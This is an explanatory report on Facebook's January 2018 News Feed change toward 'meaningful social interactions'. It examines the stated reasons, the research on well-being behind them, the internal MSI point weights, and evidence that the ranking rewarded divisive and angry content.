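# Facebook's January 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" Announcement and the Reasons Given for It

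## What Facebook announced in January 2018

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced a change to News Feed, the main scrolling page of a social network that more than two billion people used every month. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's co-founder and chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, each published a post about it that day. News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and more posts that got people talking to one another, and fewer from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg gave two reasons. Research suggested that interacting with people one cares about does more for well-being than scrolling and watching, and users had complained that posts from companies and media outlets were crowding out personal ones. Facebook made nearly all its money from advertising, but Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result of the change.

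### News Feed, ranking and Pages

Facebook launched News Feed in 2006. In its early years it was a running update on what friends and relatives were doing, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried. Facebook added advertisements in 2012, and posts from brands and publications multiplied. Those posts come from Pages, which Fortune (2018) described as the public profiles of companies, celebrities and brands, as distinct from users' personal profiles. Facebook calls posts from businesses, brands and media "public content". John Hegeman, a Facebook vice president, told Reuters that the January change would not affect paid advertisements, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018).

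Nobody can read everything that friends and Pages post in a day, so Facebook ranks the posts. Mosseri (2018) divided the process into four elements in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, and Search Engine Journal transcribed the video in which he explained them in *Facebook Discusses How Feed Algorithm Works*. The software first gathers the inventory, the posts a person has not yet seen from friends and from the publishers they follow. It then collects signals, such as how old a post is, who posted it and what kind of phone the person is using. It uses these signals to make a few dozen predictions, such as how likely the person is to comment on, share, hide or report the post. Finally, it weights the predictions and adds them into a single relevancy score, and the posts with the highest scores appear first.

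Facebook (2021) later published the arithmetic. The account describes the system as it stood three years after the announcement, but the outline is the one Mosseri gave. For each post and each viewer, the score is

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

where each Y is the predicted chance that the viewer will take a particular action (a like, a comment, a share) and each w is how much that action counts. Some invented numbers show why the weights matter so much. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's running video and a 2% chance of commenting on it, while for a news article both chances are 10%. If a like and a comment each count for 1, the video scores 0.32 and the article 0.20, so the video comes first. If a comment counts for 5, the video scores 0.40 and the article 0.60, and the order flips. Neither post has changed, and neither has the user. In practice, then, a new goal for News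 Feed means new choices about which actions to predict and how heavily to count them.

Publishers depended heavily on those choices. The analytics firm Parse.ly tracks where the readers of several hundred news sites come from, and its *Facebook declines, Google grows as battle for news audiences continues* put Facebook ahead of Google as their largest outside source of readers from June 2015. For two years afterwards, each company supplied around 35% of the visits that reached publishers through links on other sites. Some outlets relied on Facebook much more, such as the Guatemalan news site Soy 502, which got 60 to 70% of its traffic there. Brands posted articles and videos from their Pages to reach customers without paying for each view.

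Publishers' traffic from Facebook was already falling before January 2018. Across a fixed set of about 600 publishers, Parse.ly measured a 25% drop in visits from Facebook between February and October 2017, though a third of the sites gained visits. The firm could not tie the drop to any one change in ranking. Any estimate of how much the January announcement contributed to publishers' later losses has to account for this earlier decline.

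### The months before the announcement

In 2017, Facebook disclosed that Russian agents had used the network to spread inflammatory posts among American voters, and Congress held hearings. Critics said Facebook's ranking favoured misinformation, and former executives and investors said publicly that social media might be harming its users.

In October 2017, three months before the January posts, Facebook began an experiment in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. It split News Feed in two, keeping friends and family in the main feed and moving Page posts to a separate one called Explore. Pages could return to the main feed only by buying advertisements. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) collected figures from the outlets affected. Traffic fell 66% at Soy 502 and 57% at the Guatemalan magazine *Nómada*. These are the publishers'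 own numbers over short periods, but they gave other publishers an idea of how much traffic they could lose if their posts were removed from the main feed.

On 15 December two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), publicly discussed in *Hard Questions* whether time on social media is bad for people. On 4 January Zuckerberg announced that his annual "personal challenge" for 2018 was to fix Facebook's problems. DW's *Zuckerberg makes 'fixing' Facebook a personal goal* (2018) quoted his list, which ranged from dealing with abuse and with interference by nation states to making sure that time on Facebook is "time well spent". The two posts on News Feed followed a week later.

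### Zuckerberg's post

In a long extract reprinted in Stratechery's *Facebook’s Motivations*, Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing the goal he gave product teams from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions". The change would take months to reach all of Facebook's products, starting with News Feed.

For years, Facebook had officially used the word "relevant" to describe what News Feed should show people. *Building a Better News Feed for You* (Mosseri, 2016) opened by stating that News Feed exists to show people the stories most relevant to them, and it already put friends and family at the top of News Feed's values. The 2018 announcement kept that preference but lowered the standing of everything else. In 2016, Mosseri had written that people also expected their feed to inform and entertain them. In 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that passively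 reading articles or watching videos "may not be as good" for people, "even if they're entertaining or informative".

That sentence is part of his first reason, the research. He wrote that using social media to connect with people we care about "can be good for our well-being", that we can feel more connected and less lonely, and that this "correlates with" long-term measures of happiness and health. Zuckerberg wrote only that passive use may do less good, not that it does harm, and a correlation does not show which factor influences the other. He went further in conversation with the *New York Times*. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share*, he told the paper that Facebook had closely studied which kinds of posts had stressed or harmed users.

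The second reason was a complaint from users. Zuckerberg wrote that feedback had shown public content was "crowding out the personal moments" that lead people to connect. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends* (2018) quoted his explanation that video and other public content had "exploded" over the past couple of years and now outnumbered posts from friends and family.

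In his examples, Zuckerberg distinguished good public content from bad by what people do with it. He wrote that some news helps start conversations on important issues, but that too often watching a video, reading news or getting an update from a Page "is just a passive experience". The public content that remained would have to encourage meaningful interaction, as would everything else.

Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spend on Facebook and "some measures of engagement". He also expected the remaining time to be more valuable and the change to be good for the business in the long run. Mosseri told Stratechery that most of the decrease would be in time spent watching video.

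### Mosseri's statement and the Wired interview

Mosseri gave the practical details in a companion post, *Bringing People Closer Together*. Until then, he wrote, Facebook had used signals such as how many people react to, comment on or share a post to decide how high it appears. It would now also predict which posts a person might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher. These were posts that inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments, such as a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel recommendations, or a news article or video that prompts a lot of discussion.

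Space in News Feed is limited, so showing more of some posts meant showing less of others. Mosseri warned that Pages' reach (the number of people who see their posts), video watch time and website traffic might fall. Pages whose posts people generally don't react to or comment on would lose the most, while those whose posts start conversations between friends would lose less. Campbell Brown, who ran Facebook's news partnerships, emailed large publishers to say that news stories shared between friends would not suffer, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018).

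Mosseri gave live video as an example of public content that would do well, since it gets six times as many interactions on average as regular video. The figure shows that people respond to live broadcasts, but not whether they know the people they respond to. Strangers' comments on a celebrity's broadcast would count as interactions too, though they are quite different from a friend asking for advice.

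Mosseri also excluded comments won through "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into reacting. Silverman and Huang (2017) gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*. Facebook had begun demoting such posts in December 2017, and Mosseri wrote that it would continue. The rule would now matter more, since a system that rewards conversation gives every Page a reason to solicit comments.

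Facebook also said that people who wanted to keep seeing a favourite Page could choose See First, a setting that puts that Page's posts at the top of their feed. Unlike the Explore test, the update would keep Page posts in News Feed, though there might be fewer of them.

Fred Vogelstein of *Wired* asked Mosseri what had changed over the previous 18 months, and Mosseri named "the explosion of video". Pixel Envy's *Facebook’s News Feed to Deemphasize Publishers, Video* reproduced the exchange. Mosseri said people tend to sit back and watch video, usually without commenting or speaking with friends. There would therefore be less video. This was awkward for publishers, because less than a year earlier Facebook had been encouraging them to make video for it, and some had laid off staff to do so.

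Mosseri also told *Wired* that long comments would count for more than short ones, because a comment that takes some thought is more likely to get a reply or a like, and less likely to be spam or abuse. iPhone in Canada's *Facebook’s Head of News Feed Adam Mosseri Explains Recent Overhaul* (2018) quoted this passage and another in which he said the change would favour stories that inspire meaningful interactions, without valuing news or video less or friends' posts more as categories. That is hard to reconcile with his written statement of 11 January that Facebook would "also prioritize posts from friends and family over public content", where "also" suggests a separate rule. Perhaps he meant that friends' posts would rank higher anyway because they start more conversations. The difference matters to a publisher whose article sets friends arguing, since the article would benefit from a ranking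 based on conversation but lose out under a preference for friends' posts.

### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the two posts make roughly this case:

1. Using social media to connect with people one cares about can be good for well-being.
2. Passively reading articles or watching videos may not be as good, even when they inform or entertain.
3. Public content, and video above all, has grown until it crowds out personal posts in News Feed.
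4. People mostly take in public content passively, whereas posts from friends and family, and posts that start conversations, lead people to interact.
5. Software can predict which posts will lead people to interact with their friends, and showing those posts higher will produce more such interaction.
6. Facebook has a responsibility to make its services good for people's well-being as well as fun to use.
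7. Facebook should therefore rank posts from friends and family, and posts that start conversations, above other public content, and accept that people will spend less time on the site.

The research on well-being (1 and 2) and the complaint about crowding out (3) are separate reasons. The complaint could have justified the decision on its own, because users wanted more from their friends and the change would give them that. Stratechery found it striking that the company had raised the idea that Facebook might be bad for people when it did not need to. The well-being reason holds only if the interactions Facebook's software encouraged were the kind the research had found beneficial, and neither Zuckerberg nor Mosseri argued that they were.

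Some early evidence counted against the claim that public content was crowding out posts from friends and family. Mosseri (2018) ended the six-country experiment in March and reported in *Ending the Explore Feed Test* that people in surveys were less satisfied with what they saw, and that separate feeds "didn't actually help them connect more with friends and family". If public content had simply been in the way, removing it from the main feed should have helped. Facebook published no figures from the test, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge, and people may just have disliked having two feeds. Nieman Lab also ran a small survey in late 2017, in which half the participants found no news in their first ten posts, even under a very generous definition of news. That is weaker evidence, because brand posts and viral videos are public content too.

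Neither post contained a formula. Ortutay (2018), in *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing*, noted for the Associated Press that Facebook gave "scant details" on how it would define "meaningful". Beyond the remark about long comments, Mosseri did not say how much a comment, a share or a like would count relative to the others. Neither man set a target for the share of News Feed that should come from friends, the number of interactions Facebook hoped to add, or how much of people's time it was prepared to lose.

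## The research on well-being and the phrase "time well spent"

Zuckerberg's well-being argument depends on a distinction between active and passive use of social media. Active use means interacting with other people, for instance by messaging a friend or commenting on a photo, while passive use means scrolling, reading or watching without interacting with anyone. Ginsberg and Burke organised their December 2017 post around this distinction, and the studies they cited are the starting point for checking Zuckerberg's few lines on research.

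Ginsberg ran the research team for the Facebook app, and Burke is a social psychologist who had studied the internet's effects on people for more than a decade. They acknowledged the worries of serious researchers such as Sherry Turkle, who argues that mobile phones have left people "alone together", and Jean Twenge, who has linked technology to rising depression among teenagers. They answered that the effect depends on how people use the technology. They went further than Zuckerberg later did, writing that watching others from the sidelines may make people feel worse. They said Facebook had already changed News Feed to encourage interaction and reduce "passive consumption of low-quality content", a step the January announcement took on a larger scale.

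### The studies Facebook cited

The clearest support for the distinction came from research at the University of Michigan. In *Passive Facebook usage undermines affective well-being*, Verduyn and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned students to spend ten minutes either reading Facebook or posting and talking to friends on it. Those who only read were in a worse mood at the end of the day. Because the assignment was random, a preference for reading among unhappy students cannot explain the difference. The researchers then tracked people's Facebook use and mood in everyday life and found the same pattern. Passive use made people more envious, and the envy lowered their mood. The experiment, however, tested only ten minutes of use and followed mood for a single day, which is very different from years of daily use.

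The study from UC San Diego and Yale, *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well-Being* (Shakya and Christakis, 2017), fits the distinction much less well. It used three yearly surveys of American adults by the polling company Gallup. Each year, between 1,900 and 3,200 people let the researchers see how many likes they had given, links they had clicked and status updates they had posted on Facebook. Participants also rated their mental health from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

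The most informative test compared people's activity in one year with their mental health in the next, adjusting for their mental health at the start. A number of likes one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how widely people differ) was associated with mental health 7% of a standard deviation lower a year later. The figure was 8% for clicking links and 5% for status updates. These differences are small. One standard deviation of link-clicking was roughly 45 extra clicks a month, which was associated with a score about 0.06 of a point lower on the four-point mental health scale.

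Ginsberg and Burke listed this study among the harms of passive use. They mentioned the links and the likes but left out the status updates, which are hard to describe as passive. Giving a like is not obviously passive either. Shakya and Christakis suspected that the amount of use might matter more than the kind, and they suggested that people cut down and concentrate on real-world relationships. To check whether isolated people simply used Facebook more, they controlled for the number of offline friends each person named, and the results held. Some other change in people's lives could still explain both the Facebook use and the low mood. They had no counts of messages or comments, so their results don't show whether talking to close friends on Facebook does any good.

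Burke took up that question with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. Burke and Kraut (2016), in *The Relationship between Facebook Use and Well‐Being depends on Communication Type*, matched surveys of 1,910 Facebook users with the company's logs of their activity. The volunteers came from 91 countries through Facebook advertisements and took a survey once a month for three months, according to the university's release, Spice (2016), *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better*. Well-being improved among people who received comments or messages that close friends had written specifically for them. Receiving likes or reading what friends had posted for everyone made no such difference.

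Kraut and Burke (2015), in *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, had already reported much the same from a Facebook panel of almost identical size and design. They also found that broadcasting personal news to a wide circle brought no improvement in well-being. People's initial well-being did not predict how much they later heard from close friends, which makes it less likely that happy people just attract more comments. But they called their evidence correlational and warned that an event such as a serious illness could change both a person's mood and their use of the internet.

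In *Online or offline*, a summary on Facebook's research site, Burke and Kraut (2016) put the benefit at 1 to 3% for people who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends. They called the effects "all pretty small", though roughly as large as the change in well-being associated with an illness. Life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness improved, but depression and stress did not change. Yet Kraut and Burke had listed depression and stress as improving, and Ginsberg and Burke repeated the claim about depression in their post. The evidence on depression looks weaker than the post suggested.

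Two experiments at Cornell University are an odd addition to the list because they concern people looking at their own profiles, which involves no interaction with anybody and is therefore passive use by Facebook's own distinction. In one, 45 students gave a short speech, spent five minutes looking at either their own Facebook profile or a stranger's, and then read harsh feedback on the speech. Those who had looked at their own profile accepted the criticism more readily, scoring 5.9 on a nine-point scale against 4.3. Psychologists read this lack of defensiveness as a sign of secure self-worth, so the passive use seemed to do the students good. In the other experiment, 60% of students who had just received bad feedback chose their own profile as the thing they would most like to look at next, compared with 31% of those who had received neutral feedback. None of them then looked at it, so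 this experiment doesn't show whether doing so helps.

### From the research to the ranking

"Active use" is a poor name for what Burke and Kraut found beneficial, which was receiving communication from particular people. *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life* recounts that Burke and her colleagues originally sorted Facebook use into four kinds: receiving such communication, sending it, broadcasting to one's whole network, and passive consumption. Later researchers merged sending and broadcasting into "active use" and stopped considering receiving. Someone may therefore feel better after reading a sister's kind comments without writing anything, and someone who posts every day and comments on celebrities' videos may gain nothing from it.

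This matters less for posts from close friends, and here Facebook had a good reply to its critics. If News Feed puts a person's request for advice near the top, more of her close friends will see it and answer, and she will get the personal comments that Burke and Kraut linked to higher well-being. Mosseri's preference for long comments over short ones also fits their finding that written comments did more than likes. As for the lack of experiments, Kraut and Burke pointed out that few people would agree to be randomly assigned to give up the internet for long periods. The best substitute may be a panel study that follows the same people over time and uses logs instead of relying on their memories. Even a 1% improvement would be worth having on a network of two billion people.

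The reply does not apply to public posts. Mosseri also wanted to promote news articles and videos that set off a lot of discussion, and the people in those discussions are often strangers or distant acquaintances. Kraut and Burke found no improvement in well-being from communication with weaker ties on Facebook once they had accounted for close friends. An earlier survey of theirs, which began in 2000 with 922 Americans, found that people who talked more with friends and family online became less depressed, while those who went online to meet new people, or to spend time in groups made up mainly of strangers, became more depressed. The internet of 2000 was very different from Facebook, so this is weak evidence that comment threads do harm, though it is better than the evidence Facebook offered that they do good.

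There is also a problem with how Zuckerberg applied the idea of passive use. He applied it to reading articles and watching videos, but Verduyn and colleagues had traced the harm to envy, and people are surely more likely to envy a friend's holiday than a news report. Likewise, the summary in *Online or offline* reported about 1% more negative mood among people who read more stories about acquaintances. A feed with more personal posts gives people more chances to comment, but it also gives them more to compare themselves with, and most people read far more than they write. Replacing a cooking video with an acquaintance's beach photographs could therefore leave someone who reads without commenting slightly worse off.

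Facebook could have tested which effect was larger by changing the ranking for a random group of users and asking them about their well-being some months later. If the research Zuckerberg mentioned to the *New York Times* included such a test, neither he nor Mosseri gave the results in the January posts.

### How the distinction has fared since

Researchers have tested the distinction between active and passive use many times since 2018, and the results have mostly not supported it. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey-based studies published between January 2017 and October 2021. They counted how many of the 172 associations in those studies fitted the theory and were more than very small. They treated well-being (such as happiness) separately from ill-being (such as depression), because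 a person can have neither.

| What the theory predicts | Associations that fitted it |
|---|---|
| Active use goes with more well-being | 22 of 56 |
| Active use goes with less ill-being | 0 of 36 |
| Passive use goes with less well-being | 7 of 46 |
| Passive use goes with more ill-being | 15 of 34 |

So about a quarter of the associations fitted. Only 1 of 10 associations supported the claim that active private use helps, even though one might expect private communication to resemble the exchanges that Burke and Kraut studied. However, Valkenburg and colleagues left out loneliness, one of the outcomes for which Burke and Kraut had reported an improvement, so their review is not a full test of that earlier work.

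Part of the problem is measurement. The 40 studies measured active and passive use in 36 different ways. Some researchers classed likes and comments as active and an equal number as passive, and statistical analysis did not settle the question. Valkenburg and colleagues also pointed out a problem with the theory. Active use is supposed to help because it brings support and praise from others, but people take in that support by reading it, which is passive use.

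They thought the content and the person viewing it probably matter more than whether that person types anything. In some of the studies they reviewed, passive use was associated with better well-being when people looked at non-social profiles, their own profile, or posts they found enjoyable or inspiring. The result for non-social profiles is especially hard to reconcile with an argument for putting friends' posts above everything else. The effects also differ greatly between people. In one study of adolescents, the theory that passive use does harm held for only 20% of them.

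A larger analysis had similar results. *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, by Godard and Holtzman (2023), combined 141 studies of about 145,000 people. Most of the correlations were below 0.10 in size. A correlation of 0.10 means that differences in social media use account for 1% of the variation between people in, say, life satisfaction. They did find that passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes in general use, though not in social media groups. This partly supports the original warning, but it isn't enough to predict how a particular change to a feed will affect its readers.

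Later papers have not resolved the doubts about the theory, though some still rely on it. *Online Social Support* repeats that active use predicts well-being, but calls the findings on passive use and life satisfaction "inconsistent and contradictory". *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of reviews, connects active use with cyberbullying and sexting, which are also forms of interaction. For adolescents, *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* describes the evidence from surveys taken at one point in time as mixed and long-term tests as sparse. One of the long-term studies it discusses found that more browsing predicted depressive symptoms six months later, consistent with the theory, but also that depressive symptoms predicted more posting. If unhappy people post more, a survey taken at one point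 in time will make posting look harmful when it may be a way of coping.

The best recent evidence for active use comes from the pandemic. *Support from Social Media during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an experiment in which people who used social media actively for ten minutes felt more connected and less isolated than people told not to use it. This suggests that reaching out to others helps when people cannot meet. It does not show that active use is better than passive use, because nobody in the comparison group was using social media passively.

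### Where "time well spent" came from

In 2013, while working at Google, Tristan Harris circulated a slide presentation urging colleagues to stop distracting people and respect their attention. He later founded a campaign called Time Well Spent with Joe Edelman, who had worked on ways of measuring success at Couchsurfing, a website that helps travellers find local people to stay with. In a 2014 talk, Harris presented Couchsurfing's approach as a model. The company estimated how many good hours hosts and guests had spent together and subtracted the hours they had spent on the website. If a guest and a host enjoyed ten hours together after spending two hours on the site to arrange it, the site's contribution was eight hours.

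By late 2017 Zuckerberg was saying that he wanted time on Facebook to encourage "meaningful social interactions", and in January 2018 he also adopted the campaign's phrase, "time well spent". He agreed with Harris and Edelman that more hours on a site are not good in themselves. But the campaigners wanted people to judge software by what it let them do with their lives, much of it away from the screen, while Facebook was looking for interaction on Facebook. If two strangers spend an hour arguing under a news article, that counts as interaction, but Couchsurfing's measure would treat the hour as lost unless they were glad of it afterwards. Facebook did not ignore users' judgement, since it surveyed them about which posts they wanted to see, but that is a narrower question than whether the feed has improved their lives.

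Some critics paid more attention to Facebook's admission of harm than to its proposed solution. Morris (2017) published *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* the day after Ginsberg and Burke's post. On 3 January, MindBlog's *Facebook admits its sociopathic side* (2018) asked whether social media were "the drug epidemic of our times". It quoted Shakya and Christakis on likes, links and status updates together, including the part Facebook's researchers had left out.

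Harris objected to the business model itself. In February 2018 he and other former technology insiders, including the early Facebook investor Roger McNamee, launched the Center for Humane Technology. They argued that Facebook and its rivals were stuck in a race for people's attention because they needed it to make money. They had more hope for companies such as Apple, which sells devices and doesn't need its customers to keep looking at them. If they were right, Facebook would still have a strong reason to keep people scrolling even if it improved its ranking considerably.

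## The decline in personal sharing and the measure meant to reverse it

Zuckerberg's other reason for the change was that posts from businesses and media were crowding out posts from friends. He repeated it to investors on the fourth-quarter earnings call on 31 January 2018, according to Facebook's transcript, *Meta Platforms, Inc. (FB) 2017 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. On the night of the announcement, Hegeman had told Refinery29 that users consistently complained of "seeing fewer posts from friends and more from pages".

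Friends' posts can make up a smaller share of a feed because Pages post more or because friends post less. Facebook stressed the growth of public content and said little about the decline in friends' posting, although people had been writing less about their own lives for years.

Suppose a woman reads 60 posts a day, chosen from 60 new posts by her friends and 60 by Pages. If News Feed selects from each group in proportion to its number of posts, she sees 30 from friends. If the Pages then triple their output to 180, friends' posts make up a quarter of the total and she sees 15. But she would also see 15 if the Pages still published 60 posts and her friends cut back from 60 to 20.

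The two cases would look the same to her, but they need different remedies. If Pages are crowding out her friends, her friends' 60 posts are still there, and News Feed only has to put them first. If her friends are posting less, even a perfect ranking can only raise the number she sees from 15 to 20, and any further increase requires her friends to post more.

### Why people were posting less

The decline in posting became public in April 2016, when the technology news site The Information reported on confidential company data. Facebook's leaders had met less than a year earlier to discuss the problem, and the company had set up a team in London to work on it. According to Engadget's summary, *Facebook isn't so much about status updates anymore*, overall sharing fell 5.5% between mid-2014 and mid-2015, while original sharing, meaning people's own thoughts, photos and news about their lives,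 fell 21%. Original sharing kept falling into 2016, by 15%.

Facebook replied that overall sharing was similar to previous years. This hardly addresses the reported decline in personal updates, since people can share links and videos as often as before while writing less about themselves. If personal updates had made up about a quarter of all sharing and everything else had held steady, a 21% fall in updates would by itself produce the 5.5% fall in overall sharing.

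The day the report came out, Griffith (2016), in *Facebook Users Are Sharing Fewer Personal Updates and It's a Big Problem*, offered two explanations for the decline. One was that inside jokes and blurry photos felt out of place among so much professional content. The other was that Facebook had come to feel public, and people held back anything too personal because they knew distant relatives, old classmates and co-workers could see it. Showing less professional content might bring personal posts back if the first explanation was right, but it would give people who worry about what a co-worker will read little reason to post more.

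In May 2018, a Facebook employee suggested that ranking itself might be partly responsible for the decline in personal sharing. Gizmodo published the employee's slides as part of the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen provided to Congress. The employee argued that because ranking hides posts people are unlikely to care about, they have little reason not to add near-strangers as friends. Friendship on the site then comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday" rather than "I care about you", which the employee thought discouraged personal sharing. However, the employee also described the evidence in favour of ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal", and some colleagues disagreed with the argument.

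Within three months of The Information's report, Facebook changed the ranking to show more posts from friends and family. When Mosseri announced the change in June 2016, he assured users that every friend's post was somewhere in their feed, and "you just have to scroll down". Moving those posts up was a sensible way to keep them from being crowded out, but it could only indirectly help with the decline in posting, by getting people more responses to what they wrote.

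*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017. Original posts had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried seemed able to stop the decline. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. According to the documents, the January 2018 change was meant to reverse the fall in comments and other engagement and to encourage original posting.

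A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem. The crowding out that users complained about was therefore also Facebook's best guess about the cause of the decline.

Facebook could have been sincerely concerned about well-being while also wanting to reverse the decline in comments and likes. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But when Zuckerberg warned in his January post that some engagement would be lost, he did not mention the existing decline or Facebook's wish to reverse it. He came closer to doing so on the investor call, where he said he expected people to interact more with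 one another over time.

On the same call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked what percentage of daily users actively contributed and how that compared with five or ten years earlier. Chief financial officer David Wehner replied that Facebook did not report that percentage, which would have helped investors judge how much of the problem was that too few people were posting.

### How Facebook counted meaningful interactions

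Eric Sheridan of UBS asked on the call how Facebook would define success. Zuckerberg answered that it was a "myth" that News Feed simply optimised for time, likes or comments. For years, he said, Facebook had asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, and had designed its systems to reach that "ground truth". He said Facebook would now ask people what created the most meaningful interactions in their lives, which could include a conversation away from Facebook about something they had seen there.

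The internal documents describe a system that relied much more on counting clicks and comments. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's 2021 report for CNN, draws on a note of 21 December 2017 about how Facebook built its measure of meaningful social interaction, or MSI. The News Feed team adopted the goal in November and had little more than a month to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment.

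Facebook drew partly on surveys, asking more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who the other person was than about whether the feedback was a comment or a share. Facebook also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts the recipients would write in response. A comment therefore got a high value partly because Facebook expected it to lead the recipient to post again.

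These were the values for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Oddly, a reshare with a few words added earned as many points as a comment, even though many people in the surveys put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

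Zuckerberg's description does not quite contradict the point system, since the surveys helped to set the points. But a survey can show that people generally value comments more than likes without showing whether a particular comment is kind or cruel. "So happy for you all" and "You people make me sick" would each earn 30 points, because each has five different words. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

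Two hypothetical posts, each seen by 200 people, show the consequences. In one, a man tells his friends that his father is home from hospital. In the other, a Page posts an article about immigration, and strangers argue in the comments. Suppose that interactions between friends keep their full value.

| | Family news | Divisive article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 40 → 40 | 20 → 20 |
| Reactions (5 points) | 10 "love" → 50 | 60 "angry" → 300 |
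| Reshares without text (5 points) | 0 → 0 | 10 → 50 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 6 → 180 | 40 → 1,200 |
| Total before adjustment | 270 | 1,570 |
| After adjusting for closeness | 270 | 471 |

The family news is surely what Zuckerberg had in mind, and most of the 200 people would probably call it the more meaningful post if surveyed. The article still scores much higher, even after the adjustment for strangers removes 70% of its points. The two posts would have scored the same if Facebook had multiplied strangers' interactions by about 0.17 instead of 0.3. If friends rather than strangers had argued under the article, it would have kept all 1,570 points.

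These totals are based on what people had already done, whereas News Feed ranked posts by predicting what each viewer would do. The article would not have come first for someone who never argues online. But a system built to produce more points would put it high in the feeds of people who do, and it probably benefits those people least.

Before the internal documents came out, outsiders had only Facebook's public statements to go on. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) interpreted the change as a deliberate attempt to optimise for well-being. In this account, Facebook chose meaningful social interaction as a proxy for well-being (something easier to measure that should rise and fall with it), made it a goal for a product team and built it into the ranking. Stray considered the case significant because a major platform had openly said it was doing this, though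 he described the measure as far from a full account of well-being. He worked at the Partnership on AI at the time, and disclosed in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) that Facebook was one of its funders.

Stray noticed that the system he reconstructed could not observe whether users' well-being was improving, because well-being changes in people's lives outside Facebook. He believed, from what Zuckerberg had told investors, that Facebook at least measured meaningful interactions by surveying users. The documents later showed that the weakness was more serious, because Facebook used points as a proxy for the survey answers, which were themselves a proxy for well-being. Facebook had chosen the points partly to predict original posts, so the measure could serve the company without helping its users.

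### Results and warnings

The change achieved part of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz reported that tests in August 2018 found it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz reported on a more positive internal note from November 2019, which credited MSI with more likes and comments between users throughout 2018. Both can be true if the note compared users with the new ranking to users without it, since comments could have fallen in both groups but less among those with the new ranking. Neither article reports that original posts recovered.

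In April 2018 Facebook also found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India. By the end of September the company was using a mixture of MSI and "appropriate amounts of video" in 11 countries, bringing back some of the video it had blamed in January for the decline in personal sharing. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits and that better ranking of public content would do more.

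The best-known complaint came from Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, who emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to get noticed. Peretti wrote that the ranking was not rewarding meaningful interactions, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months.

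Facebook's own researchers took him seriously. "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a memo from November 2018, found that the more negative comments a post linking to BuzzFeed had, the more people clicked the link. A check of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This does not prove that the January change was responsible, because upsetting stories may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. But it does mean publishers could profit from making people angry, and the memo warned that some would.

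Politicians told Facebook that they were already posting more negative content. In an April 2019 report, company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80% and attributed this to the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. A party has a motive to blame software for its own bad behaviour, but parties in several countries described the same incentive, the one the point values would create. Nieman Lab (2021) also cited an outside report from 2019, which found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many Pages.

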